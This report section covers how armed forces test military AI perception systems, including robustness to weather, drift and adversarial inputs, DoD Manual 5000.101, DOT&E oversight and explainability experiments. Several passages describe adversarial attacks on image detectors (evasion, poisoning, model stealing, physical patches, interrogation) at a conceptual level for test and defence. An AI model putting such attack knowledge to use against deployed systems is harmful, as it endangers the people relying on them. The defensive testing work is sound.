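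Software can help find a shift before anyone has labeled the new pictures. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes a program that looks for statistical differences between operational data and training data. Such a difference is a reason to test again, but it does not measure lost performance. Autumn leaves may change the color of half the picture without affecting the detector, and a new kind of net on one truck may hide the truck completely while changing very little of the picture.

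### Inputs chosen by an enemy

Unlike haze, enemies adapt to a detector's weaknesses. Researchers group attacks on AI into several categories. Evasion gives a trained model a misleading input, poisoning corrupts its training data, and model stealing copies the model. Robustness tests mostly deal with evasion.

A result means something only if the testers state the attacker's limits, such as what the attacker knows about the model and how much of the input the attacker may change. An attacker who may change everything always wins, since parking a tank inside a barn defeats any daylight camera. For attacks on digital pictures, testers commonly limit the total change to some small amount ε (epsilon) and measure the accuracy that remains:

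$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a picture, *y* is the right answer and δ (delta) is the attacker's change. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as right only if the model answers correctly under every permitted change.

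Suppose the team cuts 1,000 small pictures out of the drone video and asks the network whether each one shows a vehicle. The network gets 900 right, but the strongest attack the testers try makes it get 300 of those wrong, leaving 600. The measured accuracy under attack is 60 percent. The true value of *A* may be lower, because a cleverer attacker could cause more errors, so an attack test can prove that a model is weak but can't prove that it is strong.

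A mathematical guarantee approaches the problem from the other side. If the network's score for "vehicle" leads its score for "no vehicle" by a margin *m*, and the lead can shrink by at most *L* for each unit of change in the picture, then no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

can reverse the answer. With a lead of 0.6 and an *L* of 3, the answer is safe against every change smaller than 0.2, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Engineers usually cannot calculate the exact *L* of a large network, so they use a figure that is certainly too high, and the guaranteed limit comes out smaller than the real one.

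If the team can guarantee that 450 of the 1,000 answers are both correct and safe, the true accuracy against the worst permitted attack lies between 45 and 60 percent. The width of that range indicates how much the testers still do not know. But the guarantee covers only changes within the stated limit. A camouflage net alters the picture far more than such limits normally allow, so the army would still have to test one by hanging it on a truck and flying the drone.

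The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to consider how an adversary could use misleading inputs to cause wrong outputs. Teams must also tell the risk owner about any known vulnerabilities that remain. The ministry does not specify how strong an attacker to assume. A team that assumes a weak attacker will have fewer vulnerabilities to report, so the risk owner should ask what kind of attacker the team assumed before looking at the robustness score.

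### Whether digital tests predict physical results

Editing images to simulate fog is much cheaper than photographing real fog, and this approach works fairly well for natural conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' scores on artificially degraded street scenes with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. Scores on the worst simulated condition tracked the real-world scores even better than the average did, which is another reason to report both.

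The match was weaker for individual kinds of weather. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which used the same real photographs, performance in simulated snow correlated strongly with real performance, but performance under simulated fog and brightness changes correlated only weakly. The paper nevertheless concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. A ministry would be unwise to rely on simulation alone, because a correlation shows only that models tend to keep their order. If three detectors find 80, 70 and 60 percent of vehicles in simulated fog and 50, 40 and 30 percent in real fog, the correlation is perfect and every simulated score is 30 points too high. Simulation might therefore help a ministry choose a supplier, but not estimate how many vehicles the supplier's detector will miss.

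Digital tests predict physical results much less consistently when the inputs are hostile. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested two detectors whose average confidence on unaltered images was 0.96 and 0.98. Digital attacks cut these figures to 0.55 and 0.77. When the researchers carried out the same attacks on real objects, confidence stayed at 0.88 and 0.93, so the digital test greatly overstated the danger.

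By contrast, *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defense for detectors that look down from the air, found that the physical attack was nearly as effective as the digital one. The physical attack reduced an undefended model's confidence to 0.01, while the model with the defense kept a confidence of 0.75. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the kind of attack that did the most damage in digital tests was not the strongest against real vehicles.

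The army therefore cannot predict how well an attack will work physically by scaling down its digital result. If its testers take only the strongest digital attack to the test range, they may leave out the one that is more dangerous in practice. Physical tests are not necessarily realistic either. *ARMOR* used palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors to study the effect of motion blur safely. The cars were a reasonable choice for a laboratory, but they are very different from a column of trucks on a muddy road.

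### The Pentagon's shared test software

The main American effort to supply robustness tests is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO. A presentation by the office, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, lists tools for each kind of test:

- **Natural degradation:** the Natural Robustness Toolkit, by the software company Kitware, alters pictures according to a model of the sensor. MIT's rAI Toolbox also generates altered inputs.
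- **Distribution shift:** a library by the company ARiA measures how similar data sets are and how far data have drifted.
- **Hostile inputs:** IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains attacks and defenses, and Two Six's Armory runs large evaluations of them.

*Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* reports that IBM has since worked with the program on a defense version of its toolbox that emphasizes uses such as drones and surveillance. Much of the collection is open source, so the detector's developer and the army's testers could run the same test and compare results.

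CDAO says JATIC is "focused entirely" on testing the AI model, starting with programs that classify images or detect objects in them. It explains that tools for models are useful in many missions, while later stages of testing require specialist knowledge of each system. The vehicle detector's network falls within this scope, but the drone, the radio link and the tablet do not. CDAO also says that a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions is one of its main problems.

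The presentation contains no robustness scores for any military system. JATIC is evidence that the Pentagon can test robustness during development, which is useful, but a list of tools belongs in the weakest grade of evidence until somebody publishes or at least records the test results. Cost should not be much of an obstacle, since Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who work from a high school, ran their whole benchmark on one consumer graphics card.

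### DARPA's battlefield attacks

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on deceptive inputs for years. An earlier program, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), released free tools for testing models against simulated attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, described techniques for defending trained models as "brand new".

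A newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with complete military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and have access to the model. The findings may not show how well the attacks would work in a real operation. DARPA's *SABER* page calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

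Laboratory tests can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. An attack that works on a laboratory picture may fail against a moving drone in bad light. A real enemy, however, can combine methods that researchers usually study separately, and can attack parts of the system that a model test leaves out. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work in the field has been "overly focused on the model". He also wants to examine sensors, data links and the surroundings, so SABER's work starts roughly where JATIC's ends.

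DARPA designed SABER as a 24-month program that begins with four months of planning. Over the next nine months, teams acting as the enemy attack autonomous ground vehicles in four exercises, and the organizers record baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. The teams then repeat the process with drones and, in a final stage, write down what they have learned. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a partner, so the methods could eventually reach the people who set binding test rules.

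The program covers AI that classifies or recognizes things and excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Proposals were due in May 2025, so on a 24-month schedule the work would run until at least May 2027. No results appear to be public, and DARPA may well classify the most useful ones. If the exercises go as planned, they will show how well AI systems resist attack under conditions much closer to real operations than those of tests on stored pictures.

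### British guidance and the Indian framework

*Measuring Robustness*, another of the training cards made with Dstl, advises developers to simulate rare cases, test with noisy and ambiguous inputs, try adversarial attacks and give the system a fallback for conditions it cannot handle. It also warns that a system must remain predictable as it adapts to surprises. For example, if the detector lowered its own threshold whenever the light faded, it might find more tanks, but the soldier would no longer know what a box on the screen meant.

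The advice is sound, but it contains no measures or pass marks, so a team could follow it and still have no measurable requirement to put in a contract. It also reports no tests, so it gives no evidence of how robust any British system is. Results from Dstl's own experiments would be a better guide.

Public descriptions of India's ETAI framework do not specify which attacks or weather conditions a robustness test should include, although India may have other robustness standards for military systems.

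### Safe behavior outside the domain

British rules are firmest about systems that leave their operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence requires systems to behave safely outside that domain, and requires teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs that fall outside the intended design but can reasonably be expected. If a system is likely to leave the domain, assurance must cover those departures, including any that an adversary causes.

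For the detector, the army could turn these rules into a table:

| Outside condition | Required response | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Snow on the ground | Warn the soldier within ten seconds | Fly over snow and time the warning |
| Dusk | Warn before recall falls below the agreed minimum | Fly every ten minutes until dark |
| Mud on the lens | Report a blocked camera | Cover part of the lens |
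| Flight above 300 meters | Mark all boxes as unreliable | Climb slowly past the limit |

The soldier's screen must not go blank in any of these cases, because the soldier would take a blank screen to mean there are no vehicles.

False warnings also have to be rare enough that soldiers believe the real ones. Suppose the army makes 1,000 flights, ten of them over snow, and the detector correctly warns of snow on nine of those ten. If it also gives a false warning on 5 percent of the other 990 flights, the soldiers will see about 59 warnings, of which only nine are real. By the time it snows, they may have stopped paying attention. A demonstration that includes only snow would not reveal this problem, so the team must also count false warnings inside the domain.

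The ministry asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". The detector can fail safe by handing the search back to the soldier. Software that keeps the drone in the air has to fail operational, meaning it continues to work in some reduced form, because shutting down would cause a crash.

An enemy may be able to exploit either choice. If smoke makes the detector hand over to the soldier, the enemy can use smoke to leave only a tired soldier looking. Handing over is still safe in that nobody reports a farmer as a tank, but the army has lost the help it paid for. The ministry therefore wants the level of confidence to reflect risk to the mission as well as safety, ethical and security risks.

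The rule's main limit is that it covers only what is "reasonably expected". The project team draws up the list, and the ministry itself considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every possible input outside the intended design. The list will include snow but may omit a new decoy, so the detector could pass every demonstration in the table and still have no suitable response to the decoy. This is one argument for runtime assurance, which is software that monitors a system while it is running. A monitor does not need a complete list of dangers, although it can also miss a decoy that looks enough like a truck. The European Defence Agency recommends that ministries manage a transition toward more runtime assurance.

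### Repeating the tests after a change

Retraining can change a system's robustness, which is why NATO's promise to test robustness throughout a system's life matters. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on pictures with mild low light. This recovered 6 to 19 percentage points of recall at the most severe level, but the improvement did not carry over to real photographs taken at night. The retraining also reduced performance in some other conditions, by an amount that depended on the detector's design.

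A change of camera or a new type of enemy camouflage can make old results out of date even if the model stays the same. To keep its promise, NATO would need to decide which events require retesting and which parts of the original test to repeat. Its strategy calls for the alliance and its members to develop security certification requirements for AI, including audits for "stress-testing", but sets no intervals or measures. For the army's detector, a workable rule would be to repeat all the degradation and attack tests after every retraining, and a smaller set whenever the season or the enemy's equipment changes.

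## Operational tests with military users

A detector with excellent scores on stored video may not help the soldiers who use it. An operational test can reveal this, because a unit carries out a mission with the complete system while other soldiers try to stop the unit.

### From a model's score to a mission's result

Suppose the army gives the invented vehicle detector to an infantry platoon that has taken the standard training course. The platoon has to find vehicles in a stretch of farmland and send their positions to its commander. A second unit plays the enemy, which testers call the opposing force. Over a series of missions it hides 100 vehicles, and it may use nets, smoke and decoys, or move a truck when it hears the drone. Trackers on the vehicles let the testers work out afterwards what happened to each one:

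| Stage | Vehicles left |
|---|---|
| The opposing force hides them | 100 |
| They come into the camera's view | 80 |
| The detector draws a box around them | 72 |
| The soldier notices the box | 60 |
| The soldier decides the vehicle is real and reports it | 54 |
| The commander gets a usable position in time | 50 |

The detector found 72 of the 80 vehicles in view, which is the 90 percent the contract requires, but the commander learned about only half the vehicles. A test on stored video measures only how many of the vehicles in view the detector finds.

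The army can also use the table to decide what to fix. Raising the detector's recall to 95 percent would add about three vehicles to the final count, if the later stages stayed the same. Getting the soldier to notice 68 of the 72 boxes, perhaps by adding a sound, would add about seven.

The army also has to test the platoon without the detector. It could run 24 missions, half of them with plain video, and decide in advance that a mission succeeds if the commander learns of at least half the vehicles. Say the platoon succeeds in nine of the twelve missions with the detector and six of the twelve without it. If the detector made no difference, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in five. Each mission occupies two units for a day, so the army may not be able to run enough of them to find out whether the detector helps.

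### A test of a helicopter warning system

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets the rules for these tests, but the armed services run them. DOT&E keeps an oversight list of programs whose test plans it has to approve. Its staff observe many of the tests, and it then reports on up to four qualities:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the unit can complete its missions with the system.
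- **Suitability:** whether the system is reliable, available, safe and supportable in ordinary use.
- **Survivability:** whether it withstands attack, including cyberattack.
- **Lethality:** whether a weapon does the damage it should.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a test of a radar warning receiver, which alerts helicopter crews to hostile radars and shows where they are. DOT&E does not call the receiver AI, but the test is a good example of how an operational test runs. Starting in November 2024, operational Army crews flew two Apache helicopters with the receiver against the ground threats at the China Lake range in California. They also flew near Los Angeles, because a big city's many radio signals could confuse the receiver.

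The Army timed how long pilots took to respond to an alert and measured how accurately the receiver showed the direction of a signal. It also surveyed the pilots about their workload and how easy the system was to use. Before the flight tests, a team acting as hackers attacked the receiver aboard an Apache in Alabama.

Although this test was fairly thorough, the crews did not fly enough hours for DOT&E to assess reliability fully, particularly for the missions of up to 11 hours that other Army helicopters may fly. The public can see how the Army tested the receiver, but DOT&E planned to put its conclusions about how well it worked in a classified report in fiscal year 2026.

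### What Manual 5000.101 covers

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains the rules for AI. Unlike the Responsible AI Toolkit, it is binding. It applies across the department and to every way it buys systems, including secret programs under special access controls.

The procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model, such as the vehicle detector, learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answers. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but the department intends to add these when it has mature ways to test them. Until then, the manual does not cover a language model that drafts orders or a drone that learned to dogfight by trial and error in a simulator. The department's general instruction on operational testing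 presumably still applies to both, but it was not written to address the problems of learned software.

Testers "may" examine the model by itself, but they "must" evaluate it together with the rest of the system, its users and the hardware it will run on. The hardware could matter a good deal for the detector, because a developer might have to compress the network to fit the drone's small computer, and compression can change what a network finds. The department tells testers to consider this effect, which they would miss if they ran the original network on a laboratory server.

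### What the test documents must contain

Every program needs an overall test strategy and a plan for each operational test. Together, they have to answer questions of roughly these kinds:

| Subject | What the documents must include |
|---|---|
| Data | Data cards; how the test data relate to the training data; which data are real and which are synthetic |
| Model | Model cards; accuracy, precision, recall and measures suited to the mission |
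| Users | How testers will evaluate people and machine as a team |
| Difficult conditions | Test cases that may push the system outside its expected limits |
| Ethics | Evidence that the system is in line with the five AI ethical principles |
| Changes | When and how often the model is trained; what to measure again after fielding |

The entry on ethics refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit "for specifics", so a binding rule relies on a voluntary questionnaire for its details. If the department stops maintaining the toolkit, the rule will become harder to interpret.

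The rules on data are stricter. The department requires an independent test set in addition to the usual sets for training, tuning and testing, and testers must withhold it from the developer. It can't share any items with the other sets. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include both familiar and new kinds of examples. For the detector, the army might set aside video of winter farmland and a new type of net that the developer has never seen. The program manager must appoint a "trusted agent" to help the testers build and maintain the data.

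If a developer's model does well on the shared test data but badly on the withheld set, the developer has probably fitted it too closely to the shared data. The withheld set would expose this as long as it really differs from the shared data. But the department allows the withheld set to be partly or even wholly synthetic, so an army could comply by using computer-generated images of tanks with the same flaws as the developer's own.

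Program managers must also make sure testers have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The British directive only recommends that teams consider such access.

### What testers must measure

For AI, testers must add to the usual measures of effectiveness and suitability. They have to look at how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also have to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognize and react to strange behavior. (How experimenters measure trust and operator workload is a subject of its own.)

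Testers might let the drone drift over snow without telling the soldier, then time how long the soldier takes to stop trusting the detector's bounding boxes, a delay that recall does not measure.

Where the department calls for survivability and lethality tests, known as live fire testing, the testers must also carry out attacks on the AI. These include poisoned data, misleading inputs, attempts to extract information, and "interrogation", which means questioning a system to learn about it. An enemy who captured the drone could interrogate the detector by showing it camouflaged trucks until it missed one.

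Testers also have to define in advance what makes a test adequate. The department suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, or identifying which combinations of conditions in the real environment are missing from the data. The second suggestion is similar to the coverage score for the sixteen farmland scenes.

Like the British directive, the manual contains no pass marks or minimum sample sizes. However, for programs on the oversight list, DOT&E can reject a plan it considers inadequate. In fiscal year 2025, it rejected one test strategy because there were not enough resources to validate the simulations the strategy relied on.

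### When the model changes

Training the same network twice on the same photographs can produce two models that behave differently, so testers must account for random variation. They must also record how often the developer trains the model and whether any training happens during the test. If the developer retrained the detector between the sixth and seventh missions, the twelve missions would test two different systems.

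Before the system enters service, the program manager must set the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must name the measures to repeat as sensors, data and threats change, and include a monitoring plan. Testers are also supposed to help detect drift in the data and support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

All this is sensible, but the manager decides when another field test is needed. One manager might require a test after every retraining, while another might require one only after "major" changes and count a season's worth of new photographs as minor. The second program will be cheaper and faster, but its test results will go out of date sooner.

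DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition. It did not single out Manual 5000.101 or give a date for replacing it. Under the January 2026 AI strategy, a separate board can also waive test requirements not set by statute. The manual therefore records the department's December 2024 decision on what a proper test should include, but program offices need to check whether all of it still binds them.

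### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The detector only advises a soldier. If the army connected it to a munition that attacked whatever the detector marked without human approval, Directive 3000.09 would apply too. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to satisfy the directive where relevant, and cites the January 2023 version.

Beyond an ordinary test, that version requires testers to find out whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or request further input from the operator. After changes to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

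For the munition, one test might have a target tank drive out of the permitted area and into a village during the attack. The munition would fail if it followed the tank, even if it had recognized the tank perfectly. Testers would also need to check what happens when the radio link fails just as the munition should request instructions. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate for either case, so the program would have to propose one.

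In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, which covers the directive in about three pages and the department's general test instruction in about one. CSIAC (2025) explains that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. Following the guidebook may better prepare a program for its operational test, but developmental tests alone cannot produce the strongest grade of evidence.

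### What the published results contain

DOT&E's oversight list in September 2025 included two programs of particular interest for AI. One is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters, and the other is the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), an Army ground station that uses AI to help turn sensor data into targets. DOT&E approved a test strategy for TITAN that year, but its list of 28 evaluation reports for the year includes neither program, which suggests that no operational test results are public for either.

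The results for other systems show why it would be unwise to assume that either will do well:

| Quality | Systems judged in fiscal 2025 | Fully satisfactory | Share in the previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 11 | 4 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitability | 13 | 3 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivability | 12 | 6 (50%) | 30% |

These figures cover all kinds of systems, and the yearly numbers are small. If the true share of effective systems were still 53 percent, a group of 11 would include four or fewer effective systems about 21 percent of the time. The nine-year averages are more informative, and they show that roughly half of the systems DOT&E judged had a significant shortcoming in effectiveness, even though their builders had normally tested them first.

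DOT&E also rates the tests themselves, and of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, it considered the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes included services fielding systems before any operational test, test versions that differed from the fielded version, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. For example, the services have to rely more on simulation to test the newest air-to-air missile software because they lack targets that resemble many modern enemy aircraft. They also have too little flight data to validate the simulation properly.

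Software that changes often is the closest published parallel to AI. The Air Force tests each major release of its Air Operations Center, which commanders use to plan and direct air operations. A release tested from October 2024 to April 2025 was effective with limitations but not suitable. The next, tested in May 2025, was effective and suitable. The difference between these consecutive releases is a strong argument for retesting after an update.

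Block 20, a newer set of software for the same center, has had no operational test. The Air Force has been fielding it in increments and intends to test it when it is mature enough. Without a test, DOT&E has too little data to comment on its effectiveness or suitability. An AI system delivered in the same way could be in daily use for years before anyone produced the strongest grade of evidence.

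American results are relatively easy to examine because US law requires DOT&E to report on its work every year. British, allied and Indian forces can run equally demanding trials without publishing comparable figures.

### Demonstrations without pass criteria

Armed forces announce far more demonstrations than operational tests. A demonstration shows that a system can do something, while a test requires the organizers to decide beforehand what would count as failure and then use the system in conditions where it could realistically fail.

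DOT&E's account of the CH-47F Block II, a transport helicopter, shows that real users and realistic flying are not enough to make an event an operational test. Soldiers have flown the helicopter in a series of "special user demonstrations", in which it met several of its requirements. DOT&E collected data at these demonstrations, but says they were not operational tests and had no approved test plans. It will use the data to supplement a formal event in 2027.

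The same distinction applies to several recent drone and AI events. In a company-led flight test in September 2024, an Army drone launched from a helicopter, took new instructions in flight and landed itself. DOT&E accepted that the test had demonstrated a limited capability, but concluded that there had been too little operational testing for even a preliminary assessment of the drone's effectiveness.

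The Navy demonstrated AI-enabled autonomy for future combat drones at a California sea range on December 11, 2025. According to ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026), the admiral in charge of the program called the demonstration "an important step" for the fleet. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't help predict how often the aircraft would act correctly in combat.

In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, with AI tools for planning attacks, some of which used language models. An official quoted in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026) said the organizers wanted to learn whether AI was ready, whether industry had tools to offer and how good those tools were. The official added that all of the hypotheses turned out to be true. Whether AI is ready is a useful question for an experiment, but a test would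 need a definition of "ready". The speed in the headline is impressive, but a commander would also want to know how many of the ten-second plans were bad.

Demonstrations can still reveal weaknesses. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, flew companies' drones near Fairbanks, Alaska. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* described the event as an incomplete snapshot of American industry's readiness. An official who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects said it showed how far US military drones were lagging. An army may learn more from a demonstration with jamming and a frank organizer than from a polished one, but neither kind produces a failure rate.

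### The smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The department estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorized civilian positions before and after:

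| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled, and the same low point of 30. The two counts may cover different groups of staff. By either count, the office lost most of its civilian posts within weeks and had recovered only some of them by January. The land team, which would normally handle a system like the vehicle detector, went from 19 posts to five.

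DOT&E also shortened its oversight list from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reasons included completed tests, canceled programs, mergers and DOT&E's judgment that some programs no longer needed oversight. The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the staff cuts, there were about three programs for each authorized civilian position. With 173 programs, there would have been nearly six per position in June 2025 and about four in January 2026.

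GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Action officers, who assess individual programs, said they had more programs than before, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

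This warning comes from people with direct knowledge, who also have an interest in the size of their office. GAO does not trace any particular faulty weapon to the cuts, and it may be too early for one to appear. Undocumented faults are also hard to count. DOT&E still approved 87 test plans during the fiscal year in which the cuts took place.

In an August 2026 letter, senators complained that the department had never provided an analysis to justify the decision (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). DOT&E planned to study where the reductions had left gaps in expertise, though this study would have been more useful before the reductions were made. In January 2025, when the office was still at full strength, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against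 emerging technologies such as AI.

AI may be more likely than other technology to escape oversight because much of it is cheap and fielded quickly. Programs are more likely to be on the oversight list if they are expensive, militarily critical or of special interest to Congress or the department. Programs on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to field equipment quickly, are often missing from it. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand their oversight. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. A service that bought the vehicle detector this way would still have to follow Manual 5000.101, but quite possibly nobody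 at DOT&E would read its test plan.

### Faster tests and independent testers

Some critics want the Pentagon to adapt its testing to AI rather than simply cut it back. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made two proposals that bear directly on operational tests (CNAS, 2025).

The first is to keep revising the measures during a program, as AI companies do, because a technical score may not correspond to performance in operations. The example in which 100 hidden vehicles led to 50 useful reports supports this. If an army learns from its first missions that soldiers overlook boxes, it should measure more than recall.

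CNAS also wants safety rules that reflect that many autonomous systems carry no crew. Testers could then find a drone's limits by flying it into smoke or jamming its radio until it crashed, losing only the drone. People on the ground still need protection, and a large autonomous aircraft is expensive to lose, as CNAS acknowledges.

Independent testing is meant to guard against the incentives of program managers, who want to deliver on time, and companies, which want to sell. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to help ensure that weapons work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities", in DOT&E's words. If the people who run a program can also revise its measures, they may drop one that their system keeps failing, even in good faith.

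Frequent testing also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a developer retrains the detector 20 times, and each version has a true detection rate of 90 percent. If the developer tests each version on 300 vehicles and picks the one with the highest score, that score will probably be about 93 percent through luck alone. The remedy is to choose a version first and then test it on vehicles that weren't used to choose it. Someone other than the developer has to hold those vehicles back, which is the purpose of the Pentagon's withheld test set.

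The two positions are compatible on most points. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to the department, including that it involve testers earlier, test repeatedly and collect continuous feedback from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. DOT&E also wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data across these stages saves time, but it brings testers closer to the program. A tester who has advised the detector's designers for two years may find it hard to tell them that it is no good.

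An army that replaces one large field trial with six smaller ones also needs staff to plan each trial, keep the withheld data secret and check what changed since the last round. DOT&E would have to oversee this work with about half the civilian positions it had in May 2025.

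## Explainability, bias and human control

Counting the vehicles a detector finds doesn't show why it missed others, whom its mistakes harm, or whether the soldier using it could have caught those mistakes in time. The ministries also promise to address these questions, under headings such as explainability, bias and human control. Testers can measure much of this, but they have to run experiments on people as well as software, and very few results are public.

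### When an error rate can replace an explanation

The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that it may be impossible to explain a trained network's individual decisions, but says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Doctors reason similarly when they prescribe a drug that has worked in trials even though nobody fully understands how it works.

The argument holds up well if an army uses a system many times, cares mainly about the overall result, and operates in the same conditions as the test. If the vehicle detector only helps a patrol decide which fields to search first, the commander can plan for one missed vehicle in ten, whatever the cause.

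The argument is weaker when conditions change. Suppose the network has learned to find tanks partly by the tracks they leave in soft ground. It finds 90 percent of tanks in October mud, but only 50 percent in January, when the ground is frozen. The October figure was accurate but did not reveal this problem. Anyone who knew that the network relied on tracks could have predicted the failure, and an enemy could have used the same knowledge to hide the tanks by raking over their tracks.

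An error rate also does little to help a soldier judge a single box on a screen. If a soldier knows only that 75 percent of boxes contain a real vehicle, he has no basis for accepting some and rejecting others. To tell which boxes are correct, he needs information about each one, such as a confidence score or a clear view of the vehicle.

People affected by a decision may also want a reason for it. If personnel software recommends dismissing a sergeant, knowing that the software is right 95 percent of the time won't help the sergeant find out whether it is wrong in this case. The UK ministry requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect people's well-being, and a decision that nobody can explain is hard to appeal.

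A known error rate can replace an explanation when use is repetitive, conditions are stable and nobody has to judge or contest a single output. Much office software comes close to meeting these conditions, but a battlefield sensor usually does not. The ministry partly allows for this difference by requiring teams to label digital systems that contain AI and recommending that models include explanations and measures of uncertainty that their users can understand. If secrecy or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full openness, teams should find another way to help people understand the system well enough.

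### How to test an explanation

A common way to explain an image network's answer is a heat map, which colors the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. Testers need to check whether the map correctly shows what influenced the network and whether it helps the soldier.

Testers can check whether a saliency map shows what the network relied on by covering the part it highlights. If the map highlights a tank's turret, they blank out the turret and run the network again. A fall in the confidence score from 0.9 to 0.3 suggests that the turret mattered, provided that blanking out an equally large patch elsewhere on the tank changes the score much less. If both changes have the same effect, the map doesn't explain the network's output.

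To find out whether the explanation helps, testers have to compare soldiers' decisions with and without it. They might show soldiers a mixture of correct and false boxes on three versions of the screen and get these results:

| Screen | Correct boxes accepted | False boxes accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Box and heat map | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Box and a prompt to check the vehicle's outline | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

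The heat map makes soldiers trust every box more and leaves them worse at telling good boxes from bad. Yet they might well have chosen it in a survey asking which screen they found most convincing. The figures are invented, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged users to question the output and check it for themselves.

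American operational testers have to evaluate interpretability, which the Department of Defense defines as how far humans can interpret a model's decisions. To check whether users can also predict the detector's behavior, testers could show soldiers 40 video clips and ask whether it will find the truck in each. The detector finds 90 percent of vehicles, so a soldier who always answered "yes" would score about 90 percent on ordinary clips without understanding the detector. Testers should therefore include enough of the detector's failures to make up half the clips.

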